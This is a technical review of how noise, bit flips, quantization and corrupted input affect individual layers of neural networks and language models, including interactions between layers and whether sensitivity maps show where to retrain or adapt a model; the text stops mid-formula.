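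In the last block, the down projection was the component most vulnerable to errors in all three models. Errors there lowered Phi's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84.00% to 76.78%, and Gemma's from 85.01% to 74.58%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the down projection concentrates errors by compressing a long list of numbers into a short one. This is doubtful because they flipped the bit in the projection's output, after the compression. ReaLM's explanation fits better, since this output goes into the final normalization with no later block to correct the error.

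Number format also affects robustness. When Huang and colleagues ran Phi's down projections with 8-bit integers, accuracy with errors rose from 79.35% to 81.74% on the same questions, while accuracy without errors fell from 84.00% to 82.93%. The integer format's cap on large errors therefore helps when errors occur, but a chip that rarely makes them would lose more accuracy than it gained.

Huang and colleagues also applied checksums only to the output and down projections. They estimate that this prevents 80 to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering about 31% of the matrix multiplications. A designer could instead cover the same share by fully protecting about 10 of Phi's 32 blocks, but this would prevent only about 31% of the loss if the blocks were equally vulnerable.

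### When the average for a layer hides the difference

A score for a whole block is therefore misleading when the blocks are alike but their components are not. A score for one component can be just as misleading, because it averages over bits. When Huang and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit while Phi was processing its prompt, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell to 62.79%, about 21 points below normal. Flipping any other bit left accuracy at 80.46% or higher. If errors affect all 16 bits equally often, the highest exponent bit alone lowers average accuracy by about 1.3 points. The loss they measured with randomly chosen bits was 1.29 points, so this bit could account for almost all of it.

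The ranking also depends on when the experimenter measures the damage. Xia and colleagues injected errors into two small language models during training. Errors in the values, attention outputs and feed-forward layers caused the largest immediate rises in training error, but these mostly faded. Errors in the queries and keys caused small immediate rises but the largest lasting ones. Softmax and the residual connection hide these errors from monitoring, but the incorrect attention still affects the weight updates. A designer who ranked components by peak error would therefore protect the wrong ones.

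Averaging over runs is reasonably safe for analog noise, because many small errors add up to similar damage in every run. With bit flips, an average loss of 1% could mean that every run gets slightly worse or that one run in a hundred fails completely. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that OPT-125M occasionally collapsed when random bits in its 8-bit weights were flipped at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or roughly 200,000 flips if all the weights in its blocks were eligible. When the researchers replayed the flips from some of these runs one at a time, they found single bits that could cause the collapse on their own. Running more random trials would have made the average more precise without identifying which bits to protect.

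## Noise in single layers and in blocks of layers of language models

Three studies from 2026 add Gaussian noise throughout a layer of a language model, or to several layers together, whereas a bit flip damages only a few numbers. In these studies, a layer is a complete transformer block. Only one study measures how well the noisy model still predicts text, while the other two measure what information a classifier can still extract from the model's internal states.

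### One noisy layer at a time in SmolLM2-135M

In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) added noise to the weights, rather than the activations, of a single layer in SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers. The noise had half the standard deviation of the layer's weights. Wietrzykowski then measured perplexity on ten English sentences and trained only the damaged layer for up to 200 steps.

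The table shows eight of the 13 layers tested. The undamaged model has a perplexity of 22.60. The last column comes from a separate test, which replaced the layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights.

| Layer (numbered from 0) | Perplexity with noise | After training that layer | Change when replaced by neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 18.5 | 17.6 | −0.6% |
| 14 | 19.4 | 18.2 | +5.0% |
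| 5 | 21.2 | 19.6 | +8.3% |
| 24 | 26.8 | 19.6 | +115% |
| 1 | 54.7 | 49.3 | +2,737% |
| 8 | 58.4 | 35.6 | +2,396% |
| 29 | 1,289 | 41.5 | 0.0% |
| 11 | 4,323 | 175.9 | +63,419% |

Layer 11 is by far the most fragile. The same relative noise in layer 10 raised perplexity only to 58.7. The layers rank differently by how well they recover. Noise did about equal damage in layers 1 and 8, but training repaired much more of it in layer 8.

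The 0.0% for layer 29 is probably not a real result, because the last layer has only one neighbour and so there was no average to replace it with. Layer 0 has the same score. Wietrzykowski classes both layers as redundant, although layer 29 was the second most fragile of the layers tested with noise.

Surprisingly, adding noise to layer 14 or 17 improved the model. Wietrzykowski calls these "anti-layers" that make the trained model worse. Perplexity had already fallen to 19.4 and 18.5 before the extra training, so the training can't explain that improvement, though it probably explains why the final values are lower still. Noise in layer 24 had harmed the model, but perplexity after training was 19.6, also well below the original 22.60. So training a single layer seems to lower perplexity on these sentences whether or not that layer was a problem. Training an undamaged layer as a control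 would have settled this, but the experiment didn't include one, and the paper doesn't state what text the training used.

A more serious problem is that the test set has only ten sentences. The drop in perplexity from 22.60 to 18.5 lowers the average log loss by 0.2 per token. If the sentences contain about 150 tokens, noise could produce the whole change by raising the predicted probability of four or five tokens from one in ten thousand to one in ten. The paper reports one perplexity per layer and no spread over repeated draws of the noise. The neighbour test doesn't support the label for layer 14 either, since replacing that layer made the model slightly worse. The extreme result for layer 11 is much too large to have come from the choice of sentences, though a different draw of the noise might change its size.

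### The same clean accuracy with different margins

Researchers often test whether a layer carries some piece of information by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the layer's activations while leaving the model unchanged. Many probes reach nearly the same high accuracy on every layer, which makes the layers look alike.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, adds noise to the activations that a probe reads. The main probe distinguishes morally loaded sentences, such as one about somebody betraying a woman, from neutral ones, such as one about somebody greeting her. A layer's critical noise is the smallest tested noise level σ at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60% (guessing would give 50%).

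To see why this can separate layers with equal accuracy, let h be the list of activations for a sentence. The probe calculates w·h + b and answers according to the sign. The distance from h to the boundary between the two answers, called the margin, is

m = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

Noise of strength σ moves h towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed distance with standard deviation σ. A sentence that the probe classified correctly stays correct with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls to 0.6 when m/σ is about 0.253, so

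σ_critical ≈ 3.9 m

Suppose every sentence has a margin of 1 in one layer and 3 in another. The probes on both layers score 100% on clean activations, but the critical noise is 3.9 for the first layer and 11.8 for the second.

The range of tested noise levels can hide this difference. The original test used only σ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and gave a score of 10 to any layer whose probe never fell below 60%. Both layers in the example would score 10, the one with the smaller margin because 10 is the next tested level above 3.9, and the other because its probe is still above 60% when the test stops. Reblitz-Richardson later extended the range to 100, and the average score for late layers then reached 30 to 44 at some stages of training.

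Most of the results come from 37 saved versions of OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model, from early in its training. Average probe accuracy was 94.2% after 4,000 training steps and 95.3% after 36,000. Mean critical noise was also nearly flat over this period, going from 13.8 to 15.0, when the noise was scaled to the size of the activations, which differs between layers and changes during training. Without scaling, it fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which made the representation seem to become much more fragile. Scaling the noise also removed most of the apparent advantage of late layers over early ones.

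The best evidence that critical noise adds information beyond probe accuracy comes from fine-tuning. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of an early version of the model, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated moral statements and one on Darwin. The best probe accuracy was 74 to 75% for all three. Critical noise, calculated directly from the margins and scaled to the activations, was 1.37 for the moral statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The evidence is thin, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the moral statements and the fables runs from 0.01 to 0.91. Applying the same scaling to the original capped test had wrongly reversed the order of the models because of the cap.

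Reblitz-Richardson added the noise to stored copies of the activations and did not run them through the later layers, so these results don't show how noise affects what the model writes. A layer might carry information that the probe reads easily but the model hardly uses. The later layers might also read the same information differently from the probe and tolerate more or less noise. Critical noise therefore measures how fragile the probe's reading is, and a layer with a low score need not be fragile in the sense used for LeNet-5 or GPT-2.

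### One noisy layer compared with a noisy block

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, sent the noise through the rest of the model. They wanted to know whether a model's internal states show that a text was in its training data. They ran each model with and without a passage from Wikipedia in its prompt and reduced the difference between the two runs to one number per layer. A classifier then predicted from these numbers whether the passage was old enough to have been in the training data.

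They measured its success by the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen training passage a higher score than a randomly chosen newer one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The standard deviation of the noise was ε times that of the layer's activations. The table gives the AUC at two noise levels, with a dash where there is no figure.

| Model | Noisy layers | No noise | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
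|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 6 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.584 |
| | 4 to 8 | 0.948 | 0.540 | 0.557 |
| | 19 to 23 | 0.948 | 0.915 | 0.893 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 0.957 | 0.956 | – |
| | 25 to 31 | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.936 |
| | 0 to 7 | 0.957 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.825 | 0.831 | – |
| | 14 to 22 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| | 0 to 7 | 0.825 | 0.540 | 0.565 |

Noise in layer 6 of Qwen lowered the score by 0.300, while the same relative noise in layer 28 of Llama lowered it by 0.001. When Yu and colleagues tested each layer alone, these two had separated old passages from new ones best in their respective models, although layer 21 of Qwen did equally well. Yu and colleagues suggest that several late layers of Llama carry the information, so the others still supply it when one is noisy. In support, they report that noise in layers 25 to 31 together lowered the score about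 20 times as much as noise in layer 28 alone.

That comparison uses ε = 0.5 for the block but ε = 0.1 for the single layer. At ε = 0.1, the block also lost only 0.001. Its loss of 0.021 at ε = 0.5 is close to the standard deviation across different splits of the data, which was 0.019. So the Llama results don't show that adding noise to a block does more harm than adding it to a single layer.

Another, simpler reason late noise does so little is that the classifier reads many layers, and noise added at layer 28 can't change the values it reads from earlier ones. Noise in the first few layers reaches nearly everything the classifier uses. The information may well be readable in many layers even if the late layers don't each compute it separately, since each layer adds to a hidden state that carries earlier results along.

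In Mistral, noise in layer 5 alone did no harm, but noise of the same strength in layers 0 to 7 brought the AUC close to chance. Perhaps the early layers can compensate for one another as long as most of them are free of noise. Or perhaps one of the other seven layers is as fragile as layer 6 of Qwen, which alone accounts for most of the drop in AUC in its block. Deciding between these explanations would require testing all eight layers separately at the same ε and comparing the sum of their drops in AUC with the drop for the whole block.

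### Two layers that cost 1 point each and 40 together

Let D_A be the accuracy lost when only layer A is noisy, D_B the same for layer B, and D_AB the loss when both are noisy. The interaction is

I_AB = D_AB − D_A − D_B

If the interaction between layers is zero, the sum of their separate losses equals the joint loss. A positive interaction means that adding noise to the layers together causes a larger loss than that sum.

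Suppose a network is 90% accurate, and layers A and B carry the same information, like P and Q in the earlier example. Noise in either one alone lowers accuracy to 89%, but noise in both lowers it to 50%. The interaction is 40 − 1 − 1 = 38 points. A and B would rank among the most robust layers in a layer profile, and a designer might put both on the noisiest hardware.

The main weakness of testing one layer at a time is that a high score doesn't show whether the layer is unimportant or has a substitute.

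Testing pairs would reveal this case, but a network with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 pairs. *Augmenting Hessians with Inter-Layer Dependencies for Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2023) gives the total, including the single-layer tests, as

L(L − 1)/2 + L

Testing the 49 weight matrices of GPT-2 individually and in pairs takes 1,225 tests, instead of 49 for the individual matrices alone. The extra work is greater if each test involves training. With noisy training, the 55 pairs of an 11-layer network would add 3,300 training runs to the 660 for its layer profile, even with the same noise strength in both layers. Testing pairs also misses information that three layers share, and GPT-2 has 18,424 groups of three matrices.

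Adding noise to every layer at once can show whether some layers interact. If the resulting loss differs clearly from the sum of the single-layer losses, some layers must interact. Agreement doesn't rule out interactions, because positive and negative ones may have cancelled out.

The measured interaction between layers also depends on the choice of measure. Suppose noise in either of two layers alone doubles a perplexity of 20, and noise in both quadruples it. The separate rises of 20 add up to 40, but the joint rise is 60, so the interaction is positive. In log loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, the separate rises add up exactly to the joint rise, so the interaction is zero.

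Wietrzykowski's results appear to show a large positive interaction on either measure. Replacing one layer's weights with values predicted from earlier layers raised perplexity by 16%. If replacing each of nine layers multiplied perplexity by 1.16, it would rise from 22.60 to about 86, but replacing nine or more layers raised it above 100,000. Replacing some of those layers individually might have raised perplexity by far more than 16%, so this comparison doesn't cleanly measure the interaction.

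### Measuring pairs of quantized layers

The most systematic measurements of interactions between layers come from mixed-precision quantization, which stores some layers with fewer bits than others. In *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Deep Vision Models with Integer Quadratic Programming*, Deng, Sharify and colleagues (2023) introduced CLADO, which tests layers separately and in pairs. In one of their examples, the task is to choose two of four layers in ResNet-34, an image classifier, to store with 2 bits.

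| Layers stored with 2 bits | Sum of separate increases in loss | Estimated joint increase | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 19 | 0.255 | 0.273 | +0.018 |
| 22 and 23 | 0.394 | 0.254 | −0.140 |

When each layer is tested separately, noise does the least damage in layers 12 and 19, but noise in layers 22 and 23 together does slightly less damage than noise in 12 and 19 together. Layers 22 and 23 are neighbouring convolutions in the same block, and the error in one apparently cancels part of the error in the other.

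CLADO measures the interactions between pairs of layers on a small set of images, then solves an optimisation problem to choose the number of bits for every layer. The measurements for ResNet-34 took about one hour on a graphics processor. Deng and colleagues estimate that testing every combination of two bit-widths across the layers would have taken at least ten million hours. They report that using the measured interactions gave ImageNet accuracy up to 15% higher than earlier mixed-precision methods.

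The results don't carry over directly to random noise. Let d_A and d_B be the errors in the weights of two layers, and let H describe how the loss curves as the weights change. Near a minimum of the loss, where its slope is close to zero, the increase is approximately

½ d_AᵀH d_A + ½ d_BᵀH d_B + d_AᵀH d_B

The last term is the interaction. A quantization error is fixed, so this term has the same value, positive or negative, every time the network runs. With independent noise that has a mean of zero, the term averages to zero. Small independent noise should therefore show almost no interaction on average, even between layers that interact strongly when quantized. The 38 points in the redundant example could only come from noise too strong for this approximation. Programming errors on an analog chip average out over many chips, but on any one chip they stay fixed and can interact like quantization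 errors.

### Scoring a layer when others are already damaged

Most later methods try to include interactions between layers without testing every pair at every precision. *Mix-QSAM* (2025), which quantizes an image-segmentation model, calculates a "synergy" only between neighbouring layers. Doing the same for GPT-2 would reduce the number of pairs from 1,176 to 48, but it would miss non-neighbouring layers that share information.

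Another approach uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result among several contributors. A researcher damages the layers one at a time in random order, records how much each adds to the loss, and averages over many orders. In the redundant example, layer A adds 1 point if it comes before B and 39 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 20. B's value is also 20, and the two add up to the joint loss of 40. These values indicate the danger much better than two scores of 1, but they don't show that protecting either layer would be enough.

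*CoopQ* (2025) estimates pairwise interactions from Shapley values and uses them to choose either 2 or 4 bits for each layer of a language model. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a storage budget among layers. It notes that these values would equal the ordinary single-layer scores if errors in different layers added up.

They often don't add up. Hill (2026), in *SaturQ*, found that quantizing parts of a language model together usually does less damage than the separate tests predict. For 24 parts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the separate scores summed to 5.9 times their Shapley values. For Qwen3-32B the ratio was 3.5. A model that is already badly damaged has less left to lose. Hill describes this with the formula

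f = c · (1 − Π(1 − a_i))

Here f is the total damage, c is its upper limit, and a_i is the share of the remaining undamaged part that layer i destroys. With 48 layers and a_i = 0.05 for each, the separate scores add up to 2.4c, but the formula gives a total of 0.91c.

For two layers, the interaction in this formula is −c·a₁·a₂, which can never be positive, so the formula can't describe two layers that back each other up. It still predicted the damage of new combinations with a median error of 6.9% for one model and 11.4% for another, so strong redundancy can't have dominated those results. This may not hold for other kinds of damage. Hill attributes the effect to the quantization of activations. But when researchers quantized the memory of a small hybrid language model, the joint damage was about twice the sum of the separate damages.

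Knowing about interactions doesn't automatically lead to better choices. Hill compared several methods by KL divergence, which measures how far the quantized model's predictions are from the original model's. The table gives the KL divergence for each method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and lower values are better.

| Method | Assumes separate scores add up | Combinations measured | 4.2 bits | 5 bits | 6 bits |
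|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelOpt AutoQuantize | Yes | None | 0.0451 | 0.0357 | 0.0301 |
| CoopQ | No | 2,410 | 0.0451 | 0.0379 | 0.0328 |
| SaturQ | No | 3 | 0.0400 | 0.0302 | 0.0233 |

CoopQ measured thousands of combinations but did no better than a method that ignores interactions. Errors in estimating so many pairs may have outweighed the benefit of including them. SaturQ fits only one extra number, the limit c. But on the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, at 5 bits, a simple rule that kept only the smallest parts at full precision scored 0.0167, almost as good as SaturQ's 0.0163.

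### How later layers make up for damage

Some interactions arise because later layers respond to the output of earlier ones. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, and replaced the output of one layer's attention part with its output for a different prompt. They then measured how much each later part added to or subtracted from the score of the model's preferred next word.

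After one layer was damaged, a later attention layer often raised the preferred word's score more than before, as if compensating for the damage. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. When the damaged layer was in the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that had contributed 2.0 to the score would lower the score by only about 0.6, and a test based on the output would underestimate the layer's normal contribution by a factor of more than three.

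Earlier work had found backup components in GPT-2 small and suggested that dropout was responsible, because it trains a network to work with parts missing. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout can't be the whole explanation, since their model was trained without it. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would reward having a backup.

Compensation of this kind doesn't necessarily make a noise profile wrong. They found that the response was roughly proportional to the damage, which fits the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues later measured in their dose experiments. Suppose noise in layer A would change the score by δ_A, and layer B cancels 70% of that change. If B also has noise of its own, δ_B, the total change is

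0.3 δ_A + δ_B

With independent noise, the variance is 0.09 Var(δ_A) + Var(δ_B). Testing A and B separately gives the same two terms, so there is no interaction. The full δ_A returns only if the noise in B is strong enough to stop B from responding. Deleting B always has this effect, so experiments that delete two components can find large interactions that mild noise in both would not produce.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers also counteract one another in undamaged models. They compared what each layer adds to the hidden state with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, the two additions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both additions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers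 further apart did not show this pattern. In OLMo 7B, the effect was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

To test whether the next layer responds to what one layer adds, they multiplied that addition by factors from 0 to 2. The next layer opposed larger additions more strongly, and the relationship was almost linear. When they removed the addition completely, the next layer tended to add something in the same direction, which made up for part of the loss.

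They also calculated how the next layer reacts to small changes in different directions. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, a change Δ becomes

(1 + λ)Δ

after the next layer. With λ = −1 the change disappears, and with λ = 0.5 it grows by half. They looked at the fifty directions in which a layer's addition was strongest, which together accounted for a little over 15% of its variance. Many of these had values near −1 and others had values near 0.5. The next layer therefore removes some parts of the addition and strengthens others, instead of shrinking all of it equally.

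About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues in Llama 3.1 8B were negative, which suggests that the next layer dampens noise in most directions, at least slightly. This matters for random noise because it is spread over all directions. But the calculation ignores any part of a change that the layer rotates into a different direction, and Patrawala and colleagues did not inject random noise to check.

Only the Phi and GPT-2 families lacked the effect. Lammie's detailed sensitivity profile for analog hardware came from GPT-2, so it may be a poor guide to models such as Llama and Mistral, whose layers routinely undo part of what the previous layer added.

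## Does the most sensitive layer show where to repair?

The usual way to use a layer profile to harden a network is to treat the most fragile layers first. Borras and colleagues ran such layers more often, and Simon and colleagues moved one to digital hardware. Both choices assume that treatment works best on the most sensitive layers. That is reasonable when the treatment only removes noise, but it may not hold for retraining, which also changes what a layer computes.

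*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff et al., 2026) tested whether the most sensitive layer shows where to repair, using five language models. The study corrupted the models' input text, for example with typos, instead of adding noise inside a layer. The disturbance therefore enters before the first layer, every layer still computes exactly, and the same misspelled question always causes the same error.

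### Three measurements for every layer

The models were Phi-3.5, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Most of the questions came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the models solve by writing out their reasoning. The six kinds of corruption were typos, text-scanning errors, wrong spacing, swapped upper and lower case, speech-like misspellings, and homophones such as "their" for "there". Labiosa and colleagues made three measurements, which they call maps, at each depth.

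The sensitivity map compares a run on clean text with a run on the corrupted version. If h_clean and h_noisy are the hidden states after a layer, averaged over all tokens, the divergence is

1 − cos(h_clean, h_noisy)

The divergence is 0 if both vectors point in the same direction. An error perpendicular to the signal and 10% of its size raises it to only about 0.005.

The causality map comes from activation patching:

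1. Run the model on the clean text and store the hidden states after one layer.
2. Run it on the corrupted text, but replace that layer's hidden states with the stored ones.
3. Among the questions that the corruption had made the model fail, count how many it now answers correctly.

As a control, they replaced the hidden states of all layers at once, which should repair nearly every failure. This repaired 100% of failures in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3, but at most 67% in the other three models, so they treat the patching results for those three as exploratory.

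The repair map shows how much accuracy on corrupted questions improves after training a small adapter in a group of neighbouring layers.

### Divergence and patching point in opposite directions

In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, divergence usually started small and grew towards the output. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma, it started large and had fallen by 20% to 60% at the last layer. Patching worked best in the early layers, peaking at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3.

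The table gives the rank correlations between the three maps for the two models that passed the patching control. A value of −1 means two maps rank the layers in exactly opposite order.

| Model | Divergence and patching | Divergence and adapter gain | Patching and adapter gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −0.88 | −0.55 | +0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.72 | +0.63 | −0.64 |

Only the first column is statistically significant, and its reported p-values below 0.001 seem too low. Neighbouring layers give similar values, so the 32 layers of each model provide only as much evidence as three to five independent measurements. With four independent points, two unrelated rankings would be exact opposites one time in 24.

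Part of the negative correlation may also come from the patching method. If the patch replaces only the prompt's hidden states, the KV cache still holds entries from the corrupted text for every layer before the patched one, and the model attends to them as it generates its answer. The share of corrupted entries left in the cache grows with the depth of the patch, from almost none at layer 1 to almost all near the output. Early patches would then work better than late ones in any model, and the correlation would be negative wherever divergence grows with depth.

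This can't fully explain Phi-3.5, where divergence starts high. Its correlation could still be negative if divergence drops sharply after the first few layers and then rises slowly, because a rank correlation doesn't account for the size of the initial peak.

Divergence is also a poor measure of harm. On three further kinds of typo, the final divergence was about five times higher in Llama-3 than in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3 still correctly answered 87 to 90% of the questions it had got right on clean text, compared with 60 to 72% for Phi-3.5. Some divergence may be harmless, or even useful, if it records that the text looks unusual.

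### Adapters do the most harm in the middle

The adapters were of a common type called LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. With the settings used here, the layer computes with

W + 2BA

B has four columns and A has four rows, so adapting a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights means training about 33,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Labiosa and colleagues placed adapters in the attention part of about five neighbouring layers at a time and trained them on corrupted GSM8K questions with correct solutions. They ran the training three times for each group of layers. The table shows the average change in accuracy on corrupted questions, in percentage points.

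| Adapted layers | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 | −4.0 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | – | −7.8 |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −9.9 | −13.6 |

Adapters in the deepest layers were roughly neutral, and those in the middle did considerable harm. Adapting all layers was worse than adapting any single group in the table. Layers 10 to 14 of Llama-3, which are missing from the table, are an exception. Adapting them led to a loss of 12.2 points when Labiosa and colleagues later trained a new set of adapters. The new adapters otherwise confirmed the pattern, with losses of 5.9 points in the worst group of Phi-3.5 and 7.6 points in the worst group of Qwen, though the tiny gain in Qwen's last layers became a tiny loss.

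Since almost no adapter helped, the sweep mainly shows where adapters do the least damage. The training settings may be partly responsible. In Mistral, every group lost between 4.3 and 19.4 points, but one group retrained at a fifth of the learning rate gained 0.1. The paper leaves Mistral out of its conclusions for this reason. A lower learning rate might have reduced the losses in the other models too. In Gemma, adapters changed accuracy by less than a point wherever they were placed.

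Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the layers picked out by divergence and patching are the worst places for an adapter. Their results only partly support this. In Phi-3.5, patching picked out layers 1 to 8, but adapters there did much less harm than in the next ten layers. In Llama-3 and Qwen, divergence was highest near the output, where adapters did the least harm, so choosing the layers with the highest divergence would have been the best option available. Neither choosing nor avoiding the layers that these methods pick out is a reliable way to place an adapter.

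In the first three models Labiosa and colleagues studied, adapter gains correlated with two properties of the unmodified layers: how many directions the attention weights use, and how large their gradients are. Before testing Qwen, they used these properties to predict that layers 8 to 11 would be the best place for an adapter, but those layers were the worst.

### How an early change disturbs later layers

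The proposed explanation is "cascade disruption". An adapter changes how its layer processes every input, including clean text, so all later layers receive inputs they were not trained on. An adapter in an earlier layer affects more of the network.

To measure this, Labiosa and colleagues ran clean text through the original and adapted models and calculated the divergence between them at each layer. The divergence was necessarily zero before the adapter, then began at the adapter and persisted through every later layer. Summed over all the affected layers, it was largest for the earliest adapters. But early adapters have more layers after them, so their totals would tend to be larger even if they disturbed each layer no more than late ones. For example, a constant divergence of 0.01 would add up to 0.27 over the 27 layers that follow an adapter in layers 0 to 4, and to zero after an adapter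 in the last group.

Groups with more disruption also tended to lose more accuracy, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.66 in four models. Each correlation is based on only six groups, and none is statistically significant. The explanation also doesn't fit the ranking, because the earliest adapters caused the most disruption but the middle ones reduced accuracy the most. Later layers may have more opportunity to compensate for an early change, or the middle layers may do more of the calculation that these maths problems need.

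The adapters that covered all layers give better evidence for the mechanism. They lowered accuracy on clean questions by 8.1 points in Phi-3.5, 11.4 in Llama-3 and 14.1 in Qwen, close to the losses on corrupted questions. So most of the loss came from damage to ordinary computation, and the adapters did hardly anything to counter the typos.

The loss also depends on how many layers are adapted. Adapting three, five and seven layers in the middle of Phi-3.5 lowered the score by 2.8, 5.3 and 7.8 points, or about one point per layer. Adapting all 32 layers lowered it by only 8.6 points, so the loss stopped growing at that rate well before the whole model had adapters.

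### Long answers, short answers and answers cut off

The losses almost disappeared on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Adapters in layers 10 to 14 of Phi-3.5 lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, but those in Qwen's layers 8 to 11, which had lowered GSM8K accuracy by 7.8 points, made no difference. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that the damage builds up as a model writes. If an adapter gave each token a 0.05% chance of ruining the solution, it would hardly affect one-token answers but would ruin about 9.5% of 200-token solutions. The explanation is plausible, but the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty. Testing the same questions with short and long answers would separate these causes.

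Long answers had also distorted the researchers' first test, which cut every answer off after 100 tokens and counted it as wrong if the final number was missing. An adapter that shortened answers could therefore raise the score even if the model's reasoning got worse. When the limit was raised to 512 tokens, an apparent gain of 7.3 points from an adapter in layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5 became a loss of 3.5, and a gain of 11.6 from one in Qwen's last four layers became a loss of 7.5.

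Training for the Phi-3.5 adapter included an extra term that kept the adapted model's hidden states close to those of the original model. With the corrected test, adding this term lowered accuracy by another 1.2 to 3.9 points.

The Qwen result is also a reason to be cautious about the adapter sweep. Newly trained adapters in the same four layers scored +0.3, so two training procedures gave results 7.8 points apart, nearly as large as the difference between Qwen's best and worst layers. The retrained sweep makes the pattern by depth more believable, but an adapter's performance clearly depends on much more than its position.

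### Patching as a guide to editing a model

Earlier research had found that locating something in a model does not necessarily show where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers. They added Gaussian noise to the words naming the subject, such as "Paris", then restored clean activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the correct answer. They also used an editing method, ROME, to replace each fact with a false one by changing the weights of a single layer.

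The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the patching result raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, the method's usual target, edits worked slightly worse for facts that patching located there, with a correlation of −0.13.

These figures make patching look somewhat less informative than it is. Edits succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for patching to explain. Still, if an edit works in almost any layer, patching isn't needed to choose one. When Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to resemble the patching test, patching results did become related to editing success, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using patching to choose the layer.

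The best layer to edit can also depend on the editing method. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a small six-block model on artificial facts so they could check exactly what each edit changed. Patching pointed strongly to the first block. ROME also worked best there, but ordinary retraining preserved the other facts better when it changed the last blocks.

Patching was useful in one study of music-generating models. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, used it to find the layers that control features such as tempo or the choice of instruments. In the model Ace-Step, these were two of the 24 attention layers they examined. They then compared ways of changing such features while keeping the rest of the piece intact. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations, scored 39 to 40% higher when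 they restricted it to those two layers. A method that trains small changes to the weights scored 21 to 25% lower under the same restriction.

This makes sense because patching and steering both change activations directly without changing the weights. The more closely a test resembles a treatment, the better it may predict the treatment's effect. But resemblance isn't always enough, since *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that steering worked well in early layers of language models where patching had almost no effect.

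### When early layers are the right place

Retraining early layers can work well in image classifiers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and retrained it on a small set of corrupted ones. Retraining only the first block gave almost 3% higher accuracy on new corrupted images than retraining the whole network.

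The best block to retrain depended on how the data had changed. Middle blocks worked best when the images showed new subtypes of familiar categories, and the last layer did when the relation between image features and labels had changed. Choosing layers automatically by the size of their gradients could beat retraining the whole network, but did no better than choosing the best layers by hand.

Freezing the other layers mattered most when the network had no labels to learn from. In one test, the network kept adjusting to corrupted ImageNet pictures as they arrived. Accuracy was 46.5% without adjustment, 49.0% when only the first block could change, and 1.8% when all layers could change. Changing every layer was also the worst option with the adapters.

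It is less clear why early layers were a good choice here but a bad one for most of the adapters. One likely reason is that a blur or a change in contrast affects all images in a similar way, so a fixed change to the first layers can partly undo it, whereas a typo changes a different word each time. Lee and colleagues also retrained the network separately for each corruption and tested it only on that corruption, so their results did not reflect any harm to its performance on clean images.

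Early layers also did well in experiments that added noise during training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, trained image classifiers with noise that was deliberately harmful instead of random. For each layer, they updated the noise r several times on the same batch of images:

r ← (1 − η)r + (ε/k) · g/‖g‖

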